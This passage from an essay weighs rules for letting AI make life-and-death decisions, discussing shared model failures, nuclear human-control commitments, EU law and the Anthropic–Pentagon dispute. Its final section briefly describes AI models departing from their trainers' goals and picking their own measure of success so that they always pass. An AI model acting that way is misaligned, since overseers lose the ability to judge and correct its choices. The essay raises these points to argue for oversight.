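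Chan and Kurtis have registered an experiment that could help separate the two kinds of objection. Some participants consider an AI that acts alone, and others consider one whose decisions a human authorises or can override. If people reject the AI that acts alone at every level of performance but accept the other, their objection is probably about who decides.

Responsibility may become harder to assign as AI improves. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a human supervisor is right 90% of the time, an AI is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right 11 times out of 12. If the supervisor therefore always defers to it, she is answering for decisions she doesn't really make. Simpson and Müller would blame whoever deployed the AI carelessly. But deploying an AI becomes less careless as its record improves, so more of the remaining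 harms would be nobody's fault.

### One model in thousands of places

Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake, whereas people usually make different ones. Suppose 100 regions each have a grid operator with a 1 in 100 chance per year of a serious error, so that on average one region fails each year. Now suppose a single model runs all 100 regions, with a 1 in 200 chance per year of an error that makes them all fail at once. That averages half a regional failure per year, so the model looks twice as good by this average.

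But when one region fails, its neighbours can send power and take in patients, which they can't do if every region fails at once. If a lone failure kills 10 people and a shared failure kills 30 in each region, the operators' errors kill 10 people a year on average and the model's kill 15. A performance test that counts only errors would still favour the model. So would a fair-risk test that counts only each region's chance of a failure, and not how many people the failure would kill.

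Shared mistakes can also be harder to notice. If one judge punishes a certain group too harshly, lawyers can point to lighter sentences in other courts, but they lose that comparison if every court uses the same model. The British liver score underrated cancer patients across the country for about three years. However, one correction fixed the score everywhere, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of judges. Governments could limit the danger by introducing a model in a few places first, or by using several models, although models trained on similar data may share mistakes.

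### Nuclear launch

Official policy on nuclear weapons comes close to the refusal rule. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists commitments to human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

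The statements differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which seems to include the warnings a president receives. India's statement covers only the decisions themselves. The association notes that there are no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear powers aren't discussing how to enforce the principle.

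The United States affirms "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, according to the Swedish arms control research institute SIPRI (2026). The killing rule can't explain that difference, since armies kill people on purpose with both kinds of weapon. A better explanation is that a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy a country and nobody could undo it.

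In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the General Assembly record. The resolution's reasons are mostly capability-based, such as malfunctions, hacking and false outputs. Yet the Assembly demanded human control until nuclear weapons are eliminated, with no exception for a more reliable AI.

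Every nuclear-weapon state voted against the resolution or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its *Explanation of vote* on a broader resolution about military AI, the United States rejected any UN attempt "to assert control over AI". That objection is also about standing, but it concerns the UN's standing to make rules for states, so the American vote needn't mean that Washington wants machines to launch missiles.

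At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right can apply to a refused loan as well as to refused medical treatment, so it covers much more than life-and-death decisions. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and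 contest the decision.

The consent exception resembles the fair-risk rule, but Article 22 protects individuals rather than groups. The article would probably cover an AI that ranked named people for a vaccine, but not one that cut off a district without using anyone's personal data. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

Companies can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

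The EU AI Act, which the EU is phasing in, is more permissive. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The high-risk category includes certain systems that manage electricity supplies, rank emergency patients or help judges apply the law. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision (a human "in the loop"). It often requires only that someone can supervise the system and intervene (a human "on the loop").

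The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so an emergency triage program has to meet the Act's rules on oversight while an autonomous weapon doesn't. The reason is mainly constitutional, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, so the exclusion shouldn't be read as a moral ranking.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

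In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said it refused autonomous weapons because today's AI was not reliable enough for them and the necessary oversight and guardrails didn't exist. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, which suggests that he didn't object to them in principle.

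Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability and to surveillance on grounds of fundamental rights, so better software would answer only the objection to weapons.

Anthropic also used stronger language, saying that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei wrote that the company could not agree "in good conscience". Although these phrases sound like an in-principle objection, someone can refuse on principle to supply unreliable weapons and still supply reliable ones. Anthropic said in its complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, that it had never tested Claude for either use, so its claim of unreliability rested on its general knowledge of the model rather than on a failed weapons trial.

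The Pentagon mainly disputed Anthropic's standing to restrict how the military used its AI. At a meeting in February 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department, according to the District Court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", Fortune (2026) reported. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority didn't belong to a technology company. The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

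Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the company's two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, not on particular operations. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

So the two sides disagreed about who may set the limits. Neither relied on the view that a machine must never choose whom to kill. Anthropic's position on weapons is closest to the performance rule, plus a requirement for oversight.

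The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August the district court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

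### AI that chooses among aims

It may be a mistake to draw lessons for advanced AI from cars, missile defences and liver scores, because people set the aims of all three. A Patriot battery can mistake a Tornado jet for a missile, but it can't decide that surrender would save more lives than fighting. An advanced AI asked to protect a country might have to compare deterrence, attack and surrender, and decide how much each outcome matters. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence of how safely its cars drive, but they don't help predict what an AI would choose to value.

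This objection weakens most of the rules. The performance rule needs a measure of success, and an AI that picks its own measure can always pass. The killing rule, as it stands, applies only when a person sets out to kill, but an AI might adopt a plan that requires deaths that no one intended. Under the fair-risk rule, people accept a risk beforehand, which they can't sensibly do without knowing what the AI will try to achieve.

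The two kinds of system differ only in degree, though. The designers of the liver score wanted to measure benefit and, given the available records, measured it as survival over five years. An AI told to distribute vaccines to "reduce harm" would have to choose between saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and keeping nurses at work. The District Court also recorded as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision.

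The consistency test is still valid despite the objection, because it applies to people's principles rather than to a type of machine. Someone who would let an AI choose a country's aims in an epidemic because the AI is wise has to explain why it shouldn't also choose them in a war.

Objections based on standing become stronger when the decision is about which aims to pursue. A city may hire an engineer to build a bridge because she is good at it, but her skill doesn't entitle her to decide whether the city should build a bridge or a school. Even an AI that chose aims better than any politician would need someone to give it the authority to choose them, and people would need a way to withdraw that authority.

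The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to question a computer they had learned to trust. A government that can't follow an AI's reasons for preferring one aim to another is in a worse position, even with a year to decide, because more time helps only if somebody can tell whether the answer is wrong.
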